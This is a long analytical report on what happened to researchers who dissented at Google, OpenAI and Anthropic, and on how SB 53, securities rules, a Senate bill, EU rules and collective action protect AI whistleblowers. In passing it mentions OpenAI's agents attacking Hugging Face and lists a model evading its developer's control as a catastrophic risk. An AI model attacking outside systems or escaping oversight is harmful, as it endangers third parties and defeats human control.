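Gebru and Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 they and linguists at the University of Washington wrote the paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which warned that language models trained on huge amounts of web text use a lot of energy and repeat the prejudices in that text. In November a Google manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names from it.

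Gebru replied with conditions, including that Google tell her who had objected to the paper and why. She wrote that if Google refused, she would work out a date to leave. She also messaged an internal mailing list, complaining about how the company had treated her and advising colleagues to stop putting effort into its diversity programs.

Google replied that it accepted Gebru's resignation. It made the resignation effective immediately because, in its view, parts of the message to the mailing list were not what it expected from a manager. Gebru says she had not resigned and that Google fired her. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, emailed staff that the authors had submitted the paper for review only a day before it was due, and that it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition supporting her.

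Each side's account fits part of the record. Gebru did say she might leave, but she proposed agreeing on a date, and Google chose to end her employment that day instead. It did not give her the explanation or the transition she had asked for.

A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million from foundations. Its purpose is to do research outside the large technology companies. Joining another of them would have meant giving up that purpose, and she doesn't appear to have looked for a job at one. She stayed in her field and kept her independence but lost access to Google's models and computing power.

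Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. The company said she had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. According to press reports at the time, she had been searching her work messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. Hugging Face, a well-known AI company, hired her later that year, so the allegation didn't shut her out of the industry. But Hugging Face publishes most of its work and has fewer secrets to protect than a frontier developer.

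Both women left before ChatGPT's release led companies to bid for AI researchers, and Anthropic was only founded in 2021. A Google researcher who wanted to work on the largest models elsewhere had fewer employers to choose from then than in 2026, and those employers were hiring far fewer people.

### Aschenbrenner's dismissal and his fund

Most of what is known about Aschenbrenner's dismissal comes from his own account. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he wrote an internal memo arguing that OpenAI's defenses against foreign theft of its models and methods were "egregiously insufficient". A few colleagues and leaders read it, and he says most found it helpful. Some weeks later, after what he describes as a major security incident, he sent it to a couple of board members. The board pressed the company's leaders about security,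 and human resources gave him a formal warning.

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner several months later over a different document, a text on safety and security measures that he had shared with outside researchers. He says such sharing was normal at OpenAI, and he had removed the sensitive parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner answers that the line revealed nothing confidential, because the company had already published a goal of solving alignment within four years. He also says OpenAI told him that it fired him, rather than warning him again, because of the earlier memo.

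OpenAI disputes this. It told The New York Times in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. His account of the memo is far more detailed than OpenAI's. He says a company lawyer asked whether he and his team were loyal, which, if true, suggests that the document was not OpenAI's only concern. He had also been one of the few employees who didn't sign the November 2023 letter calling for Sam Altman's return. But OpenAI has not published its evidence, and he has an interest in being remembered for warning the board.

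He did not need a job at another AI company. In 2024 he published a long essay on the future of AI, *Situational Awareness*, and founded an investment fund of the same name. The fund's assets peaked at $45 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI hedge fund back in market after near-collapse, bets on tech stocks* (2026). In July 2026 its leveraged bets on AI companies lost money and it had to sell its publicly traded shares to Citadel, a much larger investment firm, which left it with about $10 billion, mostly in private companies.

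Even after this, his career was in good shape. The fund was still up 88.5 percent for the year at the end of September, according to Mint's *From Nvidia to gold, why this 25-year-old investor sees a $500 trillion wealth wipeout coming*, and its staff had grown from three to about 30. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch* (2026) reports that in November he was exploring a relaunch with a return to leveraged trading. Most of the fund's billions belong to his investors, but managing that much money usually pays very well.

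The fund also invested early in Anthropic and spends an estimated $18 million to $23 million a year on its Claude models. So the leaking allegation didn't stop a frontier developer from doing business with him. But selling him a service is much less risky than showing him a training method, and we can't tell from his history whether Anthropic would have hired him.

Few dismissed researchers could do the same. Aschenbrenner was 22 or 23, had spent less than two years at OpenAI, and sold investors a forecast. A researcher whose skill is finding hidden flaws in unreleased models has nothing comparable to sell after losing access to them.

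### Leike's eleven days

Leike's case is the most encouraging for a dissenter. He was OpenAI's head of alignment and, with Ilya Sutskever, led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his criticism on 17 May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities for some time and had finally "reached a breaking point".

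Leike posted that his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Transformer, although OpenAI had promised it 20 percent of the company's computing power. The same day, OpenAI said it was dissolving the team and spreading its work across other groups. Altman replied publicly that he was sad to see Leike go and agreed that the company had a lot more to do on safety.

On 28 May, eleven days after his criticism, Leike announced that he was joining Anthropic to continue the same work. In the earlier cost formula, his time without pay was almost zero, and so was his lasting loss from exclusion, because a direct competitor wanted to hire him. He may still have lost unvested OpenAI shares.

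It isn't clear whether he had Anthropic's offer before he spoke. If he did, he criticized OpenAI knowing he had another job to go to, and the case shows only that a good outside option makes people bolder. If he didn't, Anthropic saw him criticize his employer in public and hired him anyway. Either way, Anthropic had little reason to object to his criticism, since it was aimed at OpenAI and urged OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company", which was close to how Anthropic described itself.

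### Coxon's resignation and pledge

Coxon no longer wanted to work for OpenAI or Anthropic. He studied mathematics at Cambridge and worked in commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023 to work on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. In May 2026 he moved to Anthropic, which he believed was more open about safety, according to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he raised his concerns with his bosses at Anthropic. He considered a safety role there but decided against it because it also "felt like being complicit in the race".

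He resigned on 8 September and wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly. The Irish Times reports that he told a reporter the decision had been "mostly a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped". Before he left, he met Kokotajlo, who told him he was right to go. Someone who has already quit and kept working on AI can make quitting look less frightening to others.

Coxon resigned, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have attacked him or accused him of misconduct. The clearest response from inside the company came from Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes a post in which he said that Coxon was correct about the danger and that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", though it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

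In November, Coxon said that a slide Anthropic had shown investors, on how efficiently it trains its models, was an important factor in his resignation, and that he was surprised the company had made it public. The chart had no numbers on its vertical axis, and he said he would not break his confidentiality agreement to supply them, according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a bolsa lo empujó a renunciar* (2026). Because he quit and kept the figures to himself, a future employer has no leak to worry about.

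Leaving probably cost him a fortune. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report, says he left before his Anthropic shares had fully vested. AFP's French version, Boursorama's *"Dingue" de voir l'IA aux mains de géants privés* (2026), says he left before acquiring any. The French version is more likely to be right, because he had been in the job only four months and grants commonly vest nothing in the first year. Anthropic listed on the stock market ten weeks after he resigned, and most of his former colleagues became multimillionaires.

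He still has OpenAI shares from his three years there. At Stanford on 9 November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, and people on social media mocked him for it. A few days later he promised to give all the proceeds to AI safety organizations, but did not name them. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so it is too early to know how much the proceeds will be or whether he will keep his promise. Because he held the shares, he could afford to resign without another job lined up, unlike a colleague with student debt and no vested equity.

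### Why some went back and others didn't

Rank explains little of the difference between these careers. Leike was senior, but Izmailov had finished his doctorate only the year before OpenAI fired him. Both had a record of technical research that Anthropic could use immediately.

Robinson was more senior than Izmailov. He trained as a lawyer, co-founded a nonprofit, taught at Georgetown and advised the White House before OpenAI hired him, according to Mint's *Who is David Robinson?*. At OpenAI he oversaw the safety reports for 12 major model launches. His record gives him good prospects in government, universities and nonprofits, but a rival developer might need only one or two people to do the work he did at OpenAI.

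Three of the ten faced allegations about confidential information. One of them, Izmailov, was accused of leaking and later worked for a frontier developer, as did one of the seven who faced no such allegation. These numbers are too small to show that allegations are harmless, but Izmailov's case shows that an allegation doesn't automatically rule out a job at a frontier developer.

OpenAI fired Izmailov and Aschenbrenner in the same month over similar allegations. Izmailov said little in public and went on to Anthropic, while Aschenbrenner gave a long interview about the dispute and went into finance. The two also had different skills and probably different ambitions, and there is no sign that Aschenbrenner applied to an AI company and was rejected. Their cases are therefore weak evidence that a dismissed employee should keep quiet, though a cautious researcher might still draw that conclusion.

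The target of the criticism seems to matter more. Leike criticized OpenAI. Kokotajlo, Adler, Robinson and Coxon also criticized the wider race, and apparently none of those four has joined another frontier developer. In a post announcing his departure, Adler called the race toward artificial general intelligence a "very risky gamble" (Fortune, 2025). Robinson wrote that the companies building AI "aren't being nearly careful enough" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

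This pattern may exist because frontier developers avoid people who criticize the whole industry, or because such critics don't want to work for them. The second explanation is more convincing, at least for Coxon, who could hardly accept a pretraining job after saying that even safety work felt complicit. Hubinger's case is also evidence against a strict taboo on hiring or keeping such critics, because he publicly made an alarming statement about the whole industry and kept a senior job.

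Some people who object want to leave AI altogether. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026, warning of pressures to set aside "what matters most". He planned to study poetry and become "invisible", according to Tech Brew (2026). His career would look cut short in a count of who returned to the industry, although he seems to have got what he wanted. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week over its plan to put advertisements in ChatGPT and explained why in The New York Times.

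The wish to return is therefore probably the biggest difference between these people, and the hardest to observe. A proper test of whether the fear of blacklisting is justified would need people who criticized an employer and applied for another frontier job. Leike fits if he applied after deciding to speak. Korbak, Balesni and Wang, whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, may be a harder test if they apply, because rivals need their skills but the accusation against them is unresolved.

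### How fraud whistleblowers fared

Research on other industries looks much bleaker. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that employees brought about 17 percent of them to light. Of the employees whose names were public, 82 percent lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed. Many said they had to move to a different industry, and often to a different town.

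The 82 percent comes from a small group. Seventeen percent of 216 cases is about 37, and some of those employees stayed anonymous. The cases were also serious frauds at companies with more than $750 million in assets, where an employee's disclosures might send an executive to prison, so bosses had unusually strong reasons to get rid of these employees.

Surveys of ordinary workers give a much lower figure. When the Ethics Resource Center, a nonprofit, surveyed American employees in 2013, 21 percent of those who had reported misconduct said they had faced retaliation. Most of these reports stayed inside the company, and many were about things like false timesheets or a bullying manager. The gap between 21 and 82 percent comes largely from how the researchers found their whistleblowers.

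By the fraud study's standard, four of the ten AI researchers lost their jobs against their will, if one accepts Gebru's account. Leike, who described a "breaking point", might count as a fifth if that amounted to duress. The rate looks low next to 82 percent mainly because several of the ten criticized publicly only as they left, when the company could no longer fire them. At least six had voiced some concern while still employed: Gebru, Mitchell, Aschenbrenner, Leike, Robinson and Coxon. Google and OpenAI ended the jobs of the first three.

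The AI researchers did much better afterward. None of the eight whose later plans or work are known has had to give up AI as a subject, though Aschenbrenner now studies it as an investor. The most likely reason is that governments, newspapers and foundations wanted people who had worked inside a frontier developer, whereas an accountant who exposes a fraud has skills that thousands of other accountants share. Jobs with these employers often pay a fraction of what the researchers had been earning, so those who stayed in the field may still have lost income. Demand for them may also fall as more insiders leave.

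### The people missing from the table

All ten had reputations, savings or skills that made them newsworthy or made it easier for them to speak, so the table is too optimistic. A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose 100 researchers dissent. Twenty have strong prospects, and half of them become publicly known. The other 80 have weak prospects, and only 5 percent of them become publicly known. If 90 percent of the strong group and 40 percent of the weak group find a comparable job, whether or not they are publicly known, the rate is about 76 percent among the known dissenters but 50 percent among all 100.

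| | Strong prospects | Weak prospects | Total | Share who find a comparable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All dissenters | 20 | 80 | 100 | 50% |
| Publicly known dissenters | 10 | 4 | 14 | 76% |

In this invented example, someone who followed only the 14 known cases would conclude that three in four dissenters find comparable work, when only half do. This bias would disappear only if dissenters' job prospects were unrelated to whether their cases became known. The table of ten also leaves out anyone whose objection ended in a quiet compromise.

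A fairer comparison would follow everyone who left the same team and ask whether the public critics did worse than the others. Departures from OpenAI's safety staff allow a rough version of this. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left after Leike and Sutskever, none of them known at the time for a public campaign against the company. At least three, John Schulman, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jonathan Uesato, went to Anthropic. That is three in eight, compared with two in ten in the table, and groups this small could easily differ by that much through chance. The comparison would also miss a junior researcher who objected in a meeting, left a few months later and heard back from none of the four other companies.

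## Which of these costs do whistleblower laws and collective action reduce?

Whistleblower laws would do little for a junior researcher who objects in a meeting, leaves quietly and never hears back from other companies. They mostly restrict what a company does to its own staff, and they protect only some disclosures, depending on who makes them, to whom and about what.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some staff at companies that train the largest models. According to Gantt, it covers California employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed this group. The law leaves out contractors, outside auditors and probably most of the people who make models more capable. Jacob Coxon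 worked on pretraining at Anthropic, so he might not have qualified for protection.

The employee must reasonably believe that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage. The harm must also result from one of a few listed causes, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. Gantt thinks that a warning about chatbots contributing to users' psychotic episodes would probably not qualify.

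Under SB 53, an employee can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities, her manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or independent evaluators. Korbak and Balesni say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety organizations, but even if their account is entirely accurate, SB 53 wouldn't protect a conversation with METR. It would be more likely to protect Balesni's talks with a board member and a senior executive, if those talks concerned a catastrophic risk.

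SB 53 gives the employees it covers fairly strong protection. An employee can sue, recover her legal fees and ask for a temporary court order while the case continues. Once she shows that her disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. Companies can't use contracts to prevent protected disclosures. The largest developers must give covered staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, which the "Right to Warn" signers had requested. No researcher appears to have publicly brought a case under the law so far.

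Other staff can use California's general whistleblower statute, which *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes as the most important existing protection at frontier developers. The statute covers only reports of illegal conduct, so SB 53 made it more useful by creating new legal duties. If a company lies about catastrophic risk in a report that SB 53 requires, an engineer with no safety duties can report the lie as a violation of state law.

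### Securities law

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars companies, including private ones, from impeding anyone from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, for example by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for making staff give up whistleblower rewards in their exit agreements. Workers can't sue under the rule, and the government keeps the fine.

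OpenAI staff relied on this rule in their July 2024 complaint, which has had no announced outcome. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* explains how they turned a safety concern into a securities matter by alleging that OpenAI misled investors when it failed to meet its public safety commitments. This approach only works against companies that have made such commitments.

Other securities laws protect the worker more directly. The Dodd-Frank Act lets people who report to the SEC sue over retaliation, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act also protects employees of publicly traded companies who report suspected fraud to a supervisor. Anthropic's employees should therefore have gained the Sarbanes-Oxley protection when the company listed in November 2026.

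The SEC also pays rewards. Bullock and Arnold report that it had awarded over $2.2 billion to more than 444 whistleblowers since 2012, an average of about $5 million. A few large awards raise that average, and a whistleblower gets nothing unless her information leads to a successful case with large enough penalties. Still, a reward could make up for being shut out of the industry, and she doesn't have to prove that anyone refused to hire her to receive it.

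### The bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, S.1792, a U.S. Senate bill, would cover many more people. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of any employer when they report a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art system. Workers would need only a reasonable belief in what they report, and could take it to a regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor or someone else in the company with authority to act.

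A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows why the wider definition might matter. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that the company fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Her concerns might not have met SB 53's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, but they could count as a danger to public health under the bill. She would still have to show that raising them contributed to her dismissal.

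Under S.1792, a worker first complains to the Labor Department. If it hasn't made a final decision within 180 days, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she gets her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees. For a researcher who earned $60,000 a month and was out of work for a year, double back pay would be $1.44 million. The bill doesn't specify whether back pay includes lost shares, the largest item, so the parties would probably fight over them.

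S.1792 would also ban blacklisting, and that ban could stop a company from warning its rivals about a former employee. But the bill defines an employer as someone who pays the worker, so a rival that has never paid her could probably still reject her for having spoken up.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 22 groups urged the chairman of the committee responsible for the bill to support it. In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and does not appear to have passed by the start of December. If it hasn't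 become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Would a federal law override California's?

SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive either version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the safety of the most capable AI models. The original bill would have stopped states from creating new obligations on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), and whistleblower protection isn't on that list. In November 2026, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only state AI laws that are less strict, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). She has released only an outline of the new version, and the final wording could still affect SB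 53's protections.

A federal override could still weaken SB 53 indirectly. If federal rules replaced its requirements for safety plans and incident reports, employees would have fewer violations of SB 53 to report. They could report violations of the federal rules under California's general statute, but without SB 53's anonymous channel.

Anthropic's own draft bill, which it circulated to congressional offices in autumn 2026, raises the same problem. The bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers but override some state laws on those three subjects, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In a post reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, wrote that the draft leaves states free to pass whistleblower laws. Wiblin argues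 that it would eliminate most of the flagship AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Both could be right, because a state can keep its ban on retaliation but lose the safety rules whose violations staff would have reported.

### The European rules

Since August 2026 the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report violations of the EU's AI Act. It covers employees, contractors, trainees, former staff and job applicants. They can report inside the company or to an authority, and may go public if the authorities don't act in time or the danger is imminent. If a worker reports a violation and then suffers harm, the employer has to prove that it acted for another reason. The directive also explicitly forbids retaliation through industry-wide blacklisting.

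To be protected, a worker must reasonably believe that she is reporting a violation of EU law. This can cover safety concerns, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. A company that hid a dangerous test result might well be violating the Act.

National courts enforce the EU whistleblower directive, so it mainly helps people who work in an EU country. A researcher in San Francisco would struggle to use it, and Google DeepMind's London staff can't rely on it because Britain has left the EU. No frontier AI researcher appears to have publicly tested these protections.

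### What a court can give back

The table compares how far each law helps with the four main costs, assuming that the worker's disclosure qualifies.

| Protection | Dismissal | Refusal by other employers | Loss of a visa | Loss of equity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Lawsuit, possibly a fast temporary order | Little help | No right to stay | Damages possible |
| SEC rule 21F-17 | No remedy for the worker under the rule itself | None, though an SEC reward could compensate | No right to stay | Bars threats to equity that impede reports to the SEC |
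| S.1792, if it passes | Reinstatement and double back pay | Bans blacklisting by the old employer | No right to stay | Damages possible |
| EU directive | Compensation, and in some countries reinstatement | Bans blacklisting and covers job applicants | No right to stay | Compensation possible |

None of the four lets a worker stay in the country without a sponsor while she waits for a court to rule, and the immigration rules protect only people who report visa violations.

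That wait can last for years. Aviation workers already have a procedure like the one in S.1792. When John Barnett complained of retaliation by Boeing, the government's investigation took nearly four years, according to *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, and his deposition came three years later. The right to go to court after 180 days would shorten the first stage, but the court case could still take years.

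A delay like this hurts a dissenter most when her main loss is job opportunities at other companies. A judge can order her old employer to return her shares and pay her salary, but can't order four rivals to trust her. In theory, damages could include what she would have earned at those companies, but she would have to show that her old employer caused them to reject her, and applicants seldom find out why they were rejected. By the time she won, her knowledge of how to train or test a frontier model would also be years out of date.

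The researcher in the earlier example would lose $3.24 million if her company dismissed her: $2 million in equity, $240,000 in pay and $1 million in lasting loss. Suppose she has a 40 percent chance of recovering the equity and twice the lost pay after four years. At a 10 percent annual discount rate, that chance is worth about $680,000 at dismissal, or 21 percent of her loss. If her lasting loss were $5 million, it would cover only 9 percent of the total.

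These laws may help dissenters more by deterring companies from dismissing them than by letting them recover money in court. With a one-in-ten chance of dismissal, the prospect of winning in court reduces the expected cost of her statement by $68,000, from $324,000 to $256,000. If fear of a lawsuit instead cut her chance of dismissal to one in twenty, it would save her $162,000, even if she could never recover anything. But this deterrent works only if the company thinks her disclosure is protected, so the narrow wording of SB 53 weakens it even if nobody goes to court.

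### Could these laws expose trade secrets?

A frontier developer has good reason to worry about a broad right to disclose. Bullock and Arnold accept that a carelessly drafted law could let a disgruntled employee give technical secrets to a competitor without punishment. S.1792 would let an employee give any member of Congress a report explaining how someone could steal a model, and such a report would be valuable to a spy.

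The bill would protect trade secrets mainly by limiting who can receive the information. It would not protect a worker who leaks to a rival or a newspaper. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* adds that a worker can often describe a danger without revealing a secret. For example, the finding that a model can help make a weapon may not be a trade secret, even if the testing method is. The document also argues that few whistleblowers have revealed trade secrets, although companies may settle such cases quietly.

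US trade secret law lets a worker disclose secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. But it doesn't clearly protect a worker who needs to disclose a secret training detail to prove that a lawful project is dangerous. S.1792 protects only "lawful" acts, so the employer could argue that the disclosure was unlawful. Congress could fix this by explicitly letting workers disclose secrets to officials in confidence to report serious dangers as well as violations of law.

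Limiting who can receive disclosures protects companies well, but it excludes the outsiders who may understand the problem best. METR has people who can tell whether a model's written reasoning has become harder to monitor, and a regulator may not. A law could let staff talk to approved evaluators who accept strict confidentiality, but not to reporters.

### Safety in numbers

Workers can also reduce the risk of retaliation by acting together. Suppose an employer is willing to punish at most five people who sign a letter, because dismissing more would disrupt its work and attract too much attention. If 20 employees sign and the employer picks five at random, each signer has a 25 percent chance of being punished. With 1,386 signers, the chance is about 0.4 percent.

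In July 2026, 1,386 people signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. But they worked for several companies, and each company could punish five signers. With five such companies, the average risk would be 25 in 1,386, or 1.8 percent. At OpenAI, where 394 employees signed, it would be about 1.3 percent. The researcher who would lose $3.24 million would then face an expected cost of roughly $41,000, compared with $810,000 if she were one of only 20 signers there.

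But employers don't choose at random. Suppose ten of the 394 signers had organized the letter and OpenAI took four of its five targets from that group. Each organizer would face a 40 percent risk, and each other signer about 0.3 percent. So a large letter protects ordinary signers much better than the people who start it. Senior signers help too, because a company that punished a junior engineer would have to explain why it spared a vice president who had signed the same text.

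A signer is also safer if her employer can't find out that she signed, but an anonymous signature carries less weight with the public. Jasmine Wang was open about having signed. Organizers can partly avoid this problem by keeping names private until enough people have joined. If one company's staff agreed to publish only after 500 had signed, each signer's average risk would be at most 1 percent under the same assumption, no matter how early she signed.

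Nobody appears to have shown that anyone lost a job for signing "Pacing the Frontier". OpenAI fired Wang less than three months later, but she says the company told her it was for accessing an executive's email. Her case is weak evidence that signing is risky, though she was one of the signers an employer would be most likely to notice.

Acting as a group protects employees less when they disclose specific confidential information. A company can tolerate hundreds of employees who want the government to slow AI down, but probably not hundreds who publish the same confidential test result. It could still sue or dismiss the few who first obtained the result, no matter how many colleagues repeated it.

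US labor law adds some protection for employees who act together over their working conditions, though it excludes most managers. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections* cites a National Labor Relations Board ruling against a Michigan hospital that had offered staff exit agreements with broad bans on criticism and disclosure. A joint demand that a company drop its non-disparagement clauses would probably count as a demand about working conditions. A petition about the pace of AI development is a harder case, because it concerns the public more than the signers' jobs.

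### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Unlike a signed letter, a standing group can respond when an employer later punishes someone. Pamela Mishkin announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff two days after Coxon resigned. According to The Irish Times, the coalition began as an informal project to create "stronger safeguards".

Such a group could help workers combine what they know. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* argues that several Boeing workers had each noticed different hazards but didn't know about one another, so the company could dismiss their complaints one at a time. AI researchers on separate teams could have the same problem. If one knows that a safety test was cut short and another knows that managers ignored its result, together they have a much stronger case. But if they work for different companies, comparing notes could itself breach their confidentiality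 agreements.

The coalition's protection also depends on what members would do for a colleague. An employer has a strong reason to avoid an unfair dismissal if 50 hard-to-replace researchers would resign over it, but much less reason if they would only post messages of support. The coalition doesn't appear to have organized a strike or a mass resignation, or to have won anyone's job back. It also didn't prevent OpenAI from firing Korbak, Wang and Balesni three weeks after Mishkin's announcement.

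### Legal and financial help

Several organizations help people before they speak out. The AI Whistleblower Initiative lets insiders anonymously ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information, and can refer them to lawyers. This helps the many employees at frontier labs who told the initiative they weren't sure they could recognize a serious problem.

The nonprofit Psst runs a secure system where workers can deposit information and wait to see whether colleagues report something similar, which reduces the danger of going first. Encode also lists The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers who speak to the press, and the National Whistleblower Center, which makes free referrals to private lawyers. The Government Accountability Project says it has directly represented more than 8,000 whistleblowers.

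Early legal advice may be the most valuable of these services, because whether a disclosure is protected depends on small choices. A researcher who plans to show a document to an evaluator might learn that she should take it to the attorney general first. For the researcher in the earlier example, advice that cut the chance of dismissal from 10 to 7 percent would be worth about $97,000. Free representation would also help people who, like Sofia Liguori, fear a lawsuit more than dismissal.

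These services cover advice, legal help and support with the press. None of the organizations appears to promise to replace a researcher's salary until she finds work, or to make up for lost shares. Replacing frontier pay of $60,000 a month for ten dismissed researchers would take $2.4 million over four months, and replacing $2 million in unvested equity for each would take another $20 million. A fund could help more people by covering only basic living costs. At $8,000 a month, for example, it could support a junior researcher with few savings through a year of job hunting for $96,000.
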